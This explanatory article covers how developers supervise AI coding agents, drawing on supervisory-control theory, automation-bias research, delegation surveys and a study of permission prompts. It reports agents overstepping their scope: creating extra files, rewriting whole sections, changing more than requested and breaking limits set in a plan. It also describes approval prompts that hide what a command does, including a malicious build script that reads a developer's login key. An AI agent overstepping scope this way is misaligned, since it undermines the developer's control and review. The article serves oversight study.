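# Human oversight and delegation in everyday use of AI agents

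## What coding agents do and what supervising them involves

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that uses tools to pursue a goal. It can run commands, edit files, search the web or send messages, and it chooses each step after seeing the result of the previous one. Human oversight is the work of keeping an agent's actions within what people wanted. People do this by choosing the task, setting limits, approving or refusing particular actions, watching the run and checking the results. Software developers are the heaviest users of agents, mostly through coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and reported that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. People also use agents for email, shopping and documents,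 but there is much less research on how they supervise those tasks.

### One bug, from instruction to merged change

Suppose an online shop charges sales tax twice whenever a customer enters a discount code. A developer opens a coding agent in the folder that holds the shop's code, describes the fault in a sentence and asks for a fix. The language model produces only text, so it cannot open or change files itself. Some of its text is a structured request to use a tool, such as a request to open the file that computes order totals. A program around the model carries out the request and returns the file's contents, and the model then writes its next request. Each of these actions is a tool call. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by Jellyfish Research, a software vendor's research team, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The loop distinguishes agents from older assistants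 that completed the line a programmer was typing.

After reading a few files, the agent finds two functions that each add the tax. It may start a subagent, a second agent with its own instructions, to search the rest of the code for anything that depends on those functions. Before it edits a file or runs the shop's tests, it may show a permission prompt, a request for the developer's approval. The developer's answer is an action approval. Unlike reviewing code, this means deciding whether a command may run before anyone has seen what it does.

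In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 use prompts of this kind, asking for approval while the agent runs. They wrote that one request to reorganise a login module can trigger dozens of prompts, one for each file write, command and call to an outside service. Many developers therefore set some actions to auto-approve, which lets the agent take them without asking.

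The agent edits the file, runs the tests, writes a short summary and stops. That ends the turn, the stretch of work from when an agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, according to Anthropic figures from early 2026 quoted in the AI newsletter Latent Space. The developer reads the changes, sees that the agent rounded the tax at the wrong step, and tells it so, which begins a second turn. Both turns belong to one session, a continuous piece of work with the agent. When the code looks right, the developer opens a pull request, a proposal to add the changes to the team's shared code. A colleague reads it, automated tests run again, and the colleague merges it.

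The developer could affect this job at four points. Before the run, they can word the request and set standing limits on files and commands, which affect everything the agent tries. When the agent asks for permission, they can refuse. During the run, they can read the output and interrupt. Afterwards, they can review the changed lines, check the tests and decide whether to merge. Checking late is fairly safe here, since the team's records let anyone undo an edit and no customer sees the new code until someone merges and releases it. The earlier points matter more when an agent sends email or deletes data from a live database, because those actions can't be undone in the same way.

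### Sheridan's five stages

Engineers encountered this division of labour decades ago in aircraft, power stations and undersea vehicles, where a person directs a computer that operates the machinery. They named the person's role supervisory control. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) compared it to managing staff, where a manager gives general directions and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary.

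The engineer Thomas Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five stages:

- **Plan:** set the goals and subgoals, and decide what to hand to the computer.
- **Teach:** turn the plan into commands that the computer can carry out. Sheridan and Hennessy called this step "instructing". Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, used "teach", and later researchers have kept that word.
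- **Monitor:** watch the automatic operation and make small adjustments.
- **Intervene:** break in to stop a task, handle an emergency or take manual control.
- **Learn:** draw on the experience to plan better next time.

The stages repeat at different speeds. A supervisor watches and adjusts almost continuously, returns to giving new commands after an intervention, and carries lessons into the next plan only after a long delay. In the shop example, correcting the rounding error is an intervention that leads straight back to teaching.

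Sheridan and Hennessy treated partial awareness as a premise of supervisory control forty years before it became a concern with coding agents. They wrote that the supervisor "cannot simultaneously be aware of all events" in the system because it is complex and acts partly on its own. They asked designers to supply only the information needed for a decision and to alert the supervisor when something requires attention.

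### How the five stages became seven

Sheridan's machines mostly followed methods that a person had specified. A coding agent picks its own method, so Sheridan's stages of supervision might not fit. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, examined whether they do with 19 experienced developers. In a session of about 90 minutes, each developer spent up to 40 minutes on a task from their own project, using their usual agent, sharing their screen and thinking aloud. The researchers then explained Sheridan's stages and asked the developer to draw how they supervised the agent, with no requirement to follow those stages. They built a first framework from eight sessions, compared it with each of the remaining eleven, and as a result removed one stage and added one loop.

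The result has seven stages: Plan, Monitor, Wait, Review, Teach, Manual Fix and Update Assets. Much of Sheridan's Teach stage has moved into Plan. A coding agent can act on a plan in ordinary language, so developers did not need a separate step to translate it into commands. As one developer said, "the planning itself was the teaching." The Teach stage now covers only correction, when a developer finds a fault and prompts the agent again.

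Monitoring, by contrast, was divided into separate activities. Developers distinguished between watching an agent and leaving it to run, and Park and colleagues made the second a separate stage called Wait. Some developers used the time to plan another task or supervise another agent, and one mentioned watching YouTube. A developer may alternate between monitoring and waiting within a single run, reading for a while, leaving, then returning and stopping the agent if something looks badly wrong.

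Review is the other new stage. Sheridan's Monitor included judging whether the outcome was satisfactory, though his 1984 list had a separate item for discovering when the computer fails or completes its task. The developers treated assessing finished work as a distinct job that usually took more than one pass. One ran the tests, then tried out the feature by hand. Another said planning cannot replace review because a written plan condenses what the developer wants, and the agent fills the gaps with guesses that show up only in the result.

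Depending on the fault, the developer can use Teach to send the agent back to work or fix the problem personally. The second option, Manual Fix, is usually for changes that are quicker to type than to describe. In both cases, the developer then returns to Review. Sheridan's Learn becomes Update Assets, an optional stage in which the developer writes the lesson into an instruction file or other shared document that will guide the agent in later tasks. In the shop, that might be a line telling the agent where the team rounds tax.

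Park and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in these sessions. Developers may watch their agents more when researchers are observing them and they have to talk about what they are doing than when they work alone. They had also just heard Sheridan's stages, so they may have drawn something similar. This makes the differences from Sheridan's stages more convincing than the similarities, because nobody had suggested the waiting stage that the developers described.

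The researchers also applied the framework to discussions on three Reddit forums for developers, from May to August 2026. In the first 30 threads they coded, they tagged 1,114 remarks by stage. Of these, 366 were about review, while only 73 were about monitoring agents as they worked and 74 were about waiting. These counts are a poor guide to how developers spend their time, since a hard review gives them more to write about than an uneventful run.

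### Four forms of oversight

Interviews from a year earlier gave similar results. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about what they did before, during and after an agent's run, and sorted the answers into four forms of oversight.

*A priori control* is the configuration a developer does before giving the agent a task. It includes writing a file of base instructions for the project and listing things the agent must never delete. Some developers spent a lot of time on it, while one had left the agent on its default settings.

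In *co-planning*, the developer and the agent work on the task together before the agent starts to carry it out. They draft a plan, the developer questions it, and they break the job into pieces small enough to test separately. One developer who couldn't get the plan right wrote the few crucial lines of code and gave them to the agent as a starting point.

*Real-time monitoring* means following the agent's actions or its written reasoning as it works, and pausing or stopping it when necessary. The developers rarely did this, and most never set out to read the agent's reasoning. They noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as a run taking unusually long.

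*Post hoc review* happens after the agent finishes, when the developer reads the changed lines, runs tests, and asks for repairs. The interviewees talked about it more than any other form of oversight. How thoroughly they did it depended on what the code was for. One developer working on part of a larger system reported approving every line, while another was content to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype meant only for a demonstration.

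Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that monitoring was rare because the tasks were small. There is little to watch when an agent finishes quickly, and a glance at the result may be enough. If so, the finding would apply less to agents that run for hours. The sample was also narrow, with 12 of the 17 developers working at the same large technology company as the researchers. The before-during-after categories came partly from the questions, which were divided the same way, and Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the categories as an organising device.

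The frameworks line up as follows against the shop's bug fix.

| Point in the job | Sheridan | Park and colleagues | Dhanorkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Plan, Teach | Plan | A priori control, co-planning |
| At a permission prompt | No separate stage | No separate stage | No separate form |
| During the run | Monitor, Intervene | Monitor, Wait | Real-time monitoring |
| After the run | Monitor, Intervene | Review, Teach, Manual Fix | Post hoc review |
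| Between tasks | Learn | Update Assets | A priori control |

The second row is odd because most agent products depend on permission prompts, yet developers who described their own supervision did not treat answering them as a separate activity. They may consider it part of monitoring, or an interruption that hardly counts as supervision.

### Bainbridge's argument

Supervising delegated work is not necessarily easier than doing it. Bainbridge (1983) made the classic case for this in *Ironies of Automation*, writing about chemical plants and other process industries, with examples from the flight deck. She argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which is usually monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

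Taking over from an automatic controller requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator who has spent months watching the controller may have become an inexperienced one. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people retrieve best what they use often. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time. Operators also mostly have to take over when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge thought the first generation of monitors could manage because they had once done the job by hand, but that later generations would lack that experience.

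Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Bainbridge also called monitoring "an impossible task" when the computer decides faster than a person can, using more information. The person cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

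Only some of this carries over to coding agents. Watching a steady dial for half an hour is unlike supervising a turn that lasts 45 seconds and fills the screen with text, though it may be closer to supervising the longest runs. A plant operator may have to keep a dangerous process stable while working out what is wrong, whereas a developer can usually stop the agent and think. The point about speed applies fully, since an agent can change files faster than anyone can read them.

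Bainbridge's point that supervisors lose their picture of the system also applies to coding agents. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues wanted to make a very small change to agent-written code, something like a font size, and spent quite a while working out how the code was put together. As a precaution, a developer quoted by Park and colleagues periodically rewrites a risky function without the agent, "just to keep the map in my head." Neither anecdote shows that developers' underlying skills decline, which is the other half of Bainbridge's claim. Testing that would require measurements over months or years.

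### Habituation, complacency and automation bias

Psychologists distinguish several ways that even a competent person's supervision can weaken. People often mix up the terms for these, though each calls for a different remedy.

Habituation is a "decreased response to repeated stimulation", the standard definition used by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, a 2018 study of computer users. On their account, the brain forms a model of a warning when a person first sees it and compares later warnings with that model. When they match, the person pays less attention, without deciding to. The response partly recovers after a break from the warnings. A developer who reads the first permission prompt of the morning but clicks through the twentieth without reading it has habituated.

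*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on a scale for measuring the tendency toward complacency, defines it by three conditions: a person is monitoring an automated system, checks it less often than some proper standard requires, and performs worse as a result. Complacency occurs among experts as well as novices, and more readily with highly reliable systems. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), it appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A developer running one agent while planning work for another is in that position. Leaving an agent unwatched is complacent only if the task requires more checking, and a reversible edit to a test file may require no live watching.

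Automation bias is deference to a system's output. Mosier and colleagues define it as using automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring). It leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a developer never looks for the rounding change because the agent's summary of the tax fix omits it. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice from the system, as when the agent recommends deleting a correct test and the developer agrees.

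Fewer approval prompts might reduce habituation, but they would not help a developer who reads the agent's summary carefully and believes all of it.

### Intended and actual oversight

Intended oversight is the checking people say they do or plan to do, while actual oversight is the checking someone observes them doing. The two can differ even when people are honest, because people remember careful reviews better than hurried ones, and because a rule such as "I read everything" describes their policy more than what they did on a particular day.

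Surveys and interviews capture people's intentions, along with reasons that other methods cannot capture. The developer who told Dhanorkar and colleagues about approving every line said it was because coworkers in meetings rely on someone knowing exactly how the code works. The interview shows that this developer holds a demanding standard, but not how often the developer meets it. Direct observation, as in Park and colleagues' sessions, comes closer to actual behaviour, but the samples are small and the observer can influence what people do.

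Usage logs cover far more people and don't rely on anyone's memory. They record whether a developer approved a command, how quickly, and whether the developer interrupted the run. They do not record attention, so a considered approval and a reflexive one can look the same in the log. Changes in the totals are also hard to interpret, because they can come from different users or different tasks rather than a change in how people supervise. When the longest Claude Code turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January 2026, Anthropic offered two possible reasons of this kind: the number of users had doubled by mid-February, and people returning from the holidays may have replaced hobby projects with more tightly defined work.

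Neither method yields a catch rate, the share of harmful actions or faults that a reviewer stops. Calculating one requires knowing how many faults there were, and nobody knows that in ordinary work. Experiments solve this by planting faults and counting how many of them people find, but the situation is artificial. Vance and colleagues criticised earlier research on security warnings for showing people an unrealistic number of them in one short laboratory session.

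They responded with two studies. In one, they scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes as warnings recurred over a five-day working week. In the other, they followed people for three weeks as they installed apps on their own mobile devices and saw permission warnings. The first study measured attention and the second measured real decisions, but neither measured both. Both showed a decline, which makes a stronger case than either could alone.

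That kind of agreement is harder to get for coding agents because the methods often measure different parts of the job. Developers may say in a survey that they review all their code, while a log shows many approvals made in two seconds. Both may be accurate, since the survey covers finished code and the log records permission to run commands.

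## Choosing what to delegate and agreeing on a plan

### Why developers hand over work they cannot watch

Developers use agents mainly to save time. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 users of coding agents what they used them for. Most used them to finish tasks faster (80%), hand off tedious or repetitive work (64%), and explore unfamiliar code or technology (54%). Half hoped that agents would make development less mentally demanding. Of those surveyed, 83% agreed that agents reduced their workload, and 72% agreed that agents made coding more enjoyable.

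Wu and colleagues kept 203 of the 583 responses to their survey. They recruited in August and September 2026 through social media posts and referrals, mostly on LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. They offered US$6 for a valid response. They first removed 122 responses for reasons such as missing answers, duplication or failed attention checks. They then removed 251 that were completed too quickly. Completion times in the social media group fell into a fast cluster and a slow one, so the researchers dropped everyone in that group who finished in under 13 minutes, about where the clusters met. Finally, they read 38 suspicious responses and removed seven, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:". The speed cutoff probably excluded some honest people who answer quickly, but the main results were similar in direction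 in both recruitment groups. Nearly two-thirds of the remaining developers lived in the United States, and half used agents every day. The sample does not represent developers in general, and the findings rely on developers' own reports of their habits.

People delegate some work to agents because they don't want to do it themselves. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. On average, they said they would not have enjoyed doing 44% of the work they did with Claude, the company's model. They also estimated that 27% of it, including small internal tools and interactive dashboards, would not have been done otherwise. Light checking is easier to accept for these jobs because the alternative is not doing them at all.

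Colleagues also influence who uses agents. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers through the rollout of a new agent in early 2026. An engineer's odds of trying the agent were about three times as high when more than a quarter of the people under the same manager's manager had recently used it as when none had. Not everyone adopts willingly, and one of Wu and colleagues' respondents complained that the agent added more work than it solved, but that developers were "very pressured to use it".

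Watching every step would cancel much of the benefit of delegating, because a developer who reads each action as it happens is busy for the whole run and saves little besides the typing.

### Why they stay involved

A developer who has an AI agent write code is still responsible for it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 46% of respondents feared being blamed for code that they only partly understood or no longer considered their own.

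Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, studied how developers with at least three years of professional experience choose what to delegate to agents and agree on a plan. Between August and October 2025 they watched 13 developers work with agents for 45 minutes each, on tasks the developers had chosen, and then interviewed them. They also analysed survey responses from 99 others found through AI-related projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. The title refers to "vibe coding", or trusting the AI's code instead of reviewing it carefully.

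Code quality was a priority for 67 of the 99, who most often wanted correct, readable code. Eight of the 13 observed developers said agents might do more than they asked, such as creating extra files or rewriting whole sections.

The observed developers kept control partly by deciding the design. Of the eleven who were creating something new, eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised a draft from the agent, and one wrote a plan and had the agent polish it. The developers differed more in how they handled the code. Nine, all working in their own field, carefully reviewed every change. Three who were working outside their field did not necessarily read the code, but they followed the agent's decisions closely and tested what the program did. Two of them refused software packages that the agent tried to install. The remaining developer wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain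 the structure of the existing program.

"Control" therefore covers very different amounts of checking. The people who knew least about the code also read the least of it, understandably, because unfamiliar code is slow to read. As a result, work delegated outside one's expertise gets a weaker check. Developers may also have been more careful than usual in these sessions because researchers were watching.

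Understanding the system is another reason to stay involved. Six of the observed developers stressed that people must understand a codebase to review changes to software in real use. Some Anthropic staff feared losing the skills they need to supervise Claude, and a few solved problems without it to maintain those skills. Bainbridge earlier raised the same concern about plant operators.

Records of developers' work show no sign that they stop making an effort after they adopt agents. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, compared 669 developers before and after they adopted agents, with 228 developers in projects without agents as a control group. Coding effort stayed stable, testing improved somewhat, and pull request descriptions grew 77% longer. But agents can also write tests and descriptions, so these changes do not prove that people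 paid more attention.

### Whether delegation saves time

Instructing an agent and checking its work can take longer than the agent saves. That happened in a trial by METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. From February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI use on each of 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them 20% faster. The trial used early-2025 tools on large, complex projects, where the developers knew much that the AI did not.

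METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI cut task time by 18% for ten developers who had returned from the first trial and by 4% for 47 new ones. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, since the ranges run from 38% less time to 9% more for returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for new ones.

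The true savings were probably larger, because the developers most attached to AI refused to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to decline. Becker and colleagues concluded that AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, but their data could not show by how much.

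Company records show that developers produce more code with agents, though not necessarily more finished software. At Microsoft, Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimated that engineers who adopted command-line agents merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. These engineers already had other AI tools, so the increase is what the agents added. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms up to March 2026 and found that lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23% after firms adopted agents. The number of work items that teams completed and put into use did not rise detectably, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton traced the shortfall to code review, where reviews took longer and more changes went back for revision.

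Developers' own estimates are higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. The median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. People can be much faster at less valuable work, such as building a dashboard they would never have built by hand. METR's staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in 2025, reported the smallest gains in value.

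These figures go out of date quickly. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot did not measure the gain over working without AI, but such a large difference between models makes the 19% slowdown a poor guide to current agents.

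### Which tasks repay delegation

An average speed-up says little about whether to delegate a particular task. Wu and colleagues asked developers when they choose to work without an agent:

- 59% do so when the task is faster or easier to do themselves.
- 51% do so when they want to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill.
- 38% do so when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task.

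Except for the wish to learn, these are comparisons of cost, and a developer can make a rough one in advance:

delegated time = instruction + review + expected rework

Expected rework is the time each kind of repair would take multiplied by its probability, added up across all kinds. A survey of workers in general by Epoch AI, a research group, offers a rough guide to the probabilities. Respondents used 66% of AI outputs as they were or with minor revisions, revised 27% more extensively, and heavily reworked or mostly redid 5%. Scaled to total 100%, those shares are about 67%, 28% and 5%. If the repairs take 2, 20 and 60 minutes, expected rework is 0.67 × 2 + 0.28 × 20 + 0.05 × 60, or about 10 minutes. If the online shop's double-tax bug would take the developer an hour to fix by hand, but only 10 minutes to describe and 15 to review the agent's fix, delegating takes about 35 minutes including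 rework and saves about 25.

The table adds two other jobs at the same shop. One is fixing a spelling mistake on the checkout page. The other is changing old refund code whose rules nobody has written down, and it has an even chance of needing an hour's rework. All the times are invented and given in minutes.

| Job | By hand | Instruction | Review | Expected rework | Delegated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
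| Double-tax bug | 60 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 35 |
| Spelling mistake | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Refund rules | 90 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 100 |

The spelling mistake is not worth delegating because describing it takes almost as long as fixing it. One Anthropic employee said they probably wouldn't bother using Claude for a task of less than ten minutes. The refund change is not worth delegating either, because the developer has to explain unwritten rules and then check closely whether the agent understood them. Another employee called this the "cold start problem" and often did the work personally.

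These totals count the time that needs the developer's attention, not the time the agent runs, when the developer can do other work. They leave out what the developer would have learned by doing the job and the harm from any fault that review misses. They also depend on estimates, and developers in METR's 2025 study badly misjudged their own speed, so timing a few real tasks is safer than relying on memory.

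Experienced developers' preferences broadly fit this calculation. In a survey by Huang and colleagues, more respondents called agents suitable than unsuitable for simple tasks (33 to 1), repetitive tasks (26 to 0) and documentation (20 to 0). The reverse was true for complex tasks (3 to 16), work with existing or old code (3 to 17), and work requiring business rules or specialist knowledge (2 to 15). No respondents called agents suitable for high-stakes or privacy-sensitive work, and eight called them unsuitable. These counts date from 2025, and better models have probably made agents suitable for more tasks since then, but explaining and checking a task will still take effort whichever model is used.

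*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), a report on two trial days in industry, describes a similar pattern. Only one task, which involved highly repetitive code for robot movements that the developers already understood, went as well or better with the agent on both days. The developers' inexperience with agents was a major factor, and the gap in code quality narrowed between the two days. A developer's first attempts at delegation may therefore be a poor test of whether a task suits an agent.

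### How much work developers hand over

Employees in Anthropic's staff survey used Claude in about 60% of their work, but most said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20% of it. The wording of the *Claude at Work Survey* explains much of this gap. The survey asked employees what percentage of their work involved Claude and, separately, what percentage they "could currently fully delegate to Claude". Both questions offered the same five bands, from 0–20% to 80–100%.

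The 60% is an average of all the answers, rounded up from 59%. The 0 to 20% is the lowest band on the form. More than half of the respondents chose it and the rest chose higher bands, so the average could be above 20%. The lowest band includes both people who could delegate nothing and people who could delegate a sixth of their work. The form did not define "fully delegate", and Anthropic acknowledged that some people may have taken it to mean no checking and others light checking. The respondents were Anthropic employees, answering under their own names about the models of August 2025.

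Anthropic has since asked about 9,700 Claude users how much of their work AI could handle. According to The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*, 33% said it could handle 30 to 60% of their tasks, 14% said 60 to 90%, and about 4% said their entire job. The headline overstates this, because its "half" of users includes everyone who answered 30% or more. A person may still need to check tasks that AI can handle, so these answers do not show that full delegation has grown.

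JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?*, published in August 2026, covers a much broader population. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, asked over 15,000 professional developers how they had produced their work code in the previous month, then sorted them into three groups by the similarity of their answers.

| Group | Share of developers | Code fully written by agents | Written with some AI help | Written without AI |
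|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic coders | 31% | 84% | 15% | 6% |
| AI-assisted coders | 47% | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| Manual coders | 23% | 10% | 25% | 75% |

The shares of code add up to more than 100% because developers answered in ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints. JetBrains asked who wrote the code, not how much a person had to be involved. An agentic coder could plan every task and read every line and still truthfully report that agents wrote 84% of the code.

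Usage records suggest that many people keep the larger decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to judge who made each meaningful decision in a large sample of Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished. They made only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. The sample excludes runs without a person in the conversation, where people presumably decide less.

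### Why autonomy depends on the developer

Wu and colleagues tested whether developers give agents more freedom in safe work than in risky work. They asked developers to rate the autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from 1 for close supervision to 5 for independent work. Testing and documentation received a 4 or 5 most often, from 53% and 51% of those who rated them. Planning (34%) and security and compliance (39%) received those ratings least often. Ratings varied widely within each activity. For example, 12% kept the agent under close supervision for testing, and 13% let it work independently for planning.

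The researchers then used a statistical model that splits each rating into four parts:

rating = overall average + developer's tendency + activity's tendency + remainder

If Ana gives mostly 4s and Ben mostly 2s, whatever the activity, that is a difference between developers. If nearly everyone rates testing higher than planning, that is a difference between activities. If Ana trusts agents with tests but not documentation, and Ben the reverse, the model counts their disagreement as part of the remainder.

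Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variance in the ratings, compared with 2.1% for differences between activities. In rating points, the typical spread between developers was about three and a half times the spread between activities. The uncertainty ranges, 22.7% to 32.7% of the variance for developers and 0.4% to 4.8% for activities, do not overlap.

The remaining 70.3% of the variation in autonomy comes from neither a developer's general habit nor how developers treat an activity on average. It includes patterns like Ana's and Ben's, measurement error, and anything else the survey missed, which limits what anyone can conclude from these results. Part of the 27.6% may also reflect how people use rating scales, because one person may choose 4 where another would choose 3.

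The 2.1% shows that the type of activity is a poor predictor of how much freedom an agent gets. It doesn't show that developers ignore risk, because "testing" covers both a weekend game and a hospital system, and a developer may treat those very differently. Wu and colleagues suggest that the tools contribute to the weak link between activity and freedom, because many agents apply one permission setting to a whole session or project. They recommend that teams agree on permissions instead of leaving them to individual habit.

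They also asked what would make developers grant agents more autonomy. Of 175 usable answers, 66% mentioned reliability, and 59% mentioned being able to see what the agent does, limit what it can reach, or undo its mistakes.

### Agreeing on a plan

An agent is easiest to correct during planning, because it hasn't done anything yet. Developers in the Reddit discussions that Park and colleagues studied coped with the demands of supervision partly by concentrating their effort on this stage.

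A plan starts with a goal, which should describe the result the developer wants. For the shop, "charge sales tax once on orders with a discount code" is better than "fix the tax function", because the fault may be elsewhere. Twelve of the 13 developers Huang and colleagues observed thought that prompts need clear context and explicit instructions. But in laboratory tasks run by Eibl and colleagues, which Huang and colleagues cite, 65% of prompts lacked key information.

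The plan also needs limits. The shop's developer might tell the agent to leave the checkout page's design alone, install no new packages and stay out of the customer database. Limits address a common complaint, since 51% of Wu and colleagues' respondents had stepped in because an agent changed more than they requested. However, an agent can still break the limits in a plan, because they are only instructions.

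The developer and the agent can both use success criteria to judge when the job is finished. Here, a new test should fail before the fix and pass afterwards, and the corrected code should calculate the totals of ten past orders correctly to the cent. It helps to write these criteria down before seeing the agent's work, because a finished result can make a weaker standard tempting. The criteria also make review quicker, which is one reason Anthropic's staff preferred to delegate work they could easily verify.

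Larger jobs need to be split into steps. One of the developers in Huang and colleagues' study wanted to let a program's users score annotations from 1 to 4. The prompt described the feature in detail, listed three steps, and told the agent to do only the first. Two other developers had plans of 70 steps or more, but neither let the agent carry out more than six at a time. The median across the 13 developers was 1.8 steps per prompt. Today's agents can manage much longer stretches, and each stop takes the developer's time. A practical limit on each stretch is the amount of work the developer would be willing to throw away if it were wrong.

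Before the agent starts, the developer can ask it to question the plan. In the shop, it might raise points the developer may not have considered, such as whether tax applies to the price before or after the discount, or whether a gift card counts as a discount code. One of the most experienced people Huang and colleagues observed, with 20 years in the job, asked the agent to challenge the proposal. Many developers would welcome such questions unprompted. Of Wu and colleagues' respondents, 57% wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

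Letting the agent write the plan is more contentious. Among Huang and colleagues' survey respondents, 13 found agents suitable for high-level planning and 23 did not. Some who used agents for planning treated it as a conversation and made the decisions themselves. An agent's draft can look complete and still rest on a wrong assumption, so a developer who approves it without thinking still shows automation bias, just at an earlier stage.

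Good planning mainly saves rework. The most common reason Wu and colleagues' respondents gave for interrupting an agent was that it had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way (65%). Correcting a misunderstanding in the plan takes a sentence and avoids another run and review. If five more minutes of planning halved the expected rework in the worked example, it would save five minutes of rework on the tax bug and only break even. On the refund rules, it would save 15 minutes of rework, reducing the delegated total from 100 minutes to 90, the same as doing the job by hand.

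The evidence that planning works is indirect. In Anthropic's session data, users a model rated as novices at their task achieved verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. The rating depended partly on how precisely users framed their directions and what they asked Claude to verify, both of which are part of a good plan. But the higher-rated users also knew more about the subject, which would help them at every later stage. A fair test would randomly assign similar developers to plan more or less.

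Some requirements only become clear when the developer sees the result. One of Huang and colleagues' participants reported trying about 30 times to get an animated web banner right, because the agent kept failing to produce what they had in mind. Other requirements depend on what the agent finds. The shop's plan assumes that one piece of code adds the tax twice, and the plan will need to change if the agent discovers that an outside payment service adds tax as well.

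A plan also gives little detail about individual commands. "Run the tests" is a sensible step, but nobody could tell from it that the shop's test script begins by emptying a database that other developers share. The developer can find that out only by reading the script or checking the command before it runs.

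## Answering an agent's requests for permission

### What a prompt shows and what it hides

When the shop's agent asks to run the tests, the developer may see a prompt with a short command, such as `npm test`, and buttons to allow or refuse it. The command only names a script stored elsewhere in the project, so allowing it allows everything in that script, including the line that empties the shared database.

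Products differ in how much information they show when asking for permission. Wang and colleagues found that most prompts in commercial agents consist of the raw command on a single line. A programmer can often interpret that, but someone using an agent to sort their email usually can't. Some products, including ChatGPT Actions, ask whether to allow an action without giving any context. Others, such as Google's Gemini CLI, add an explanation of the risk. The most informative prompts preview the changed lines, but products show these previews for file edits, where a mistake is usually easy to reverse, and not for commands.

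*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. In 31 of them, part of the cause was an approval prompt that did not make clear to the user what would happen. Some prompts contain commands that are too long to follow. When a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, the prompt contained a small program that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and then searched for the result.

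Short commands can hide what they will run. For example, `python3 setup.py` runs whatever code is in the file. Zhong and colleagues also describe a developer who approves `cargo build`, the standard command for compiling a Rust program. The project depends on a malicious package, whose build script reads the key the developer uses to log in to other computers. The prompt gives no sign of this. Because people mostly post such reports after something has gone wrong, the collection shows how prompts fail but not how often.

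To answer a permission request well, a person has to predict what the command will change on the machine it runs on, whether it will send data anywhere, and whether anyone could undo its effects. They also have to decide whether the command falls within what they asked for. Wu and colleagues point out that a command's effects may never appear in the code, so reviewing the code afterwards may not reveal a bad decision.

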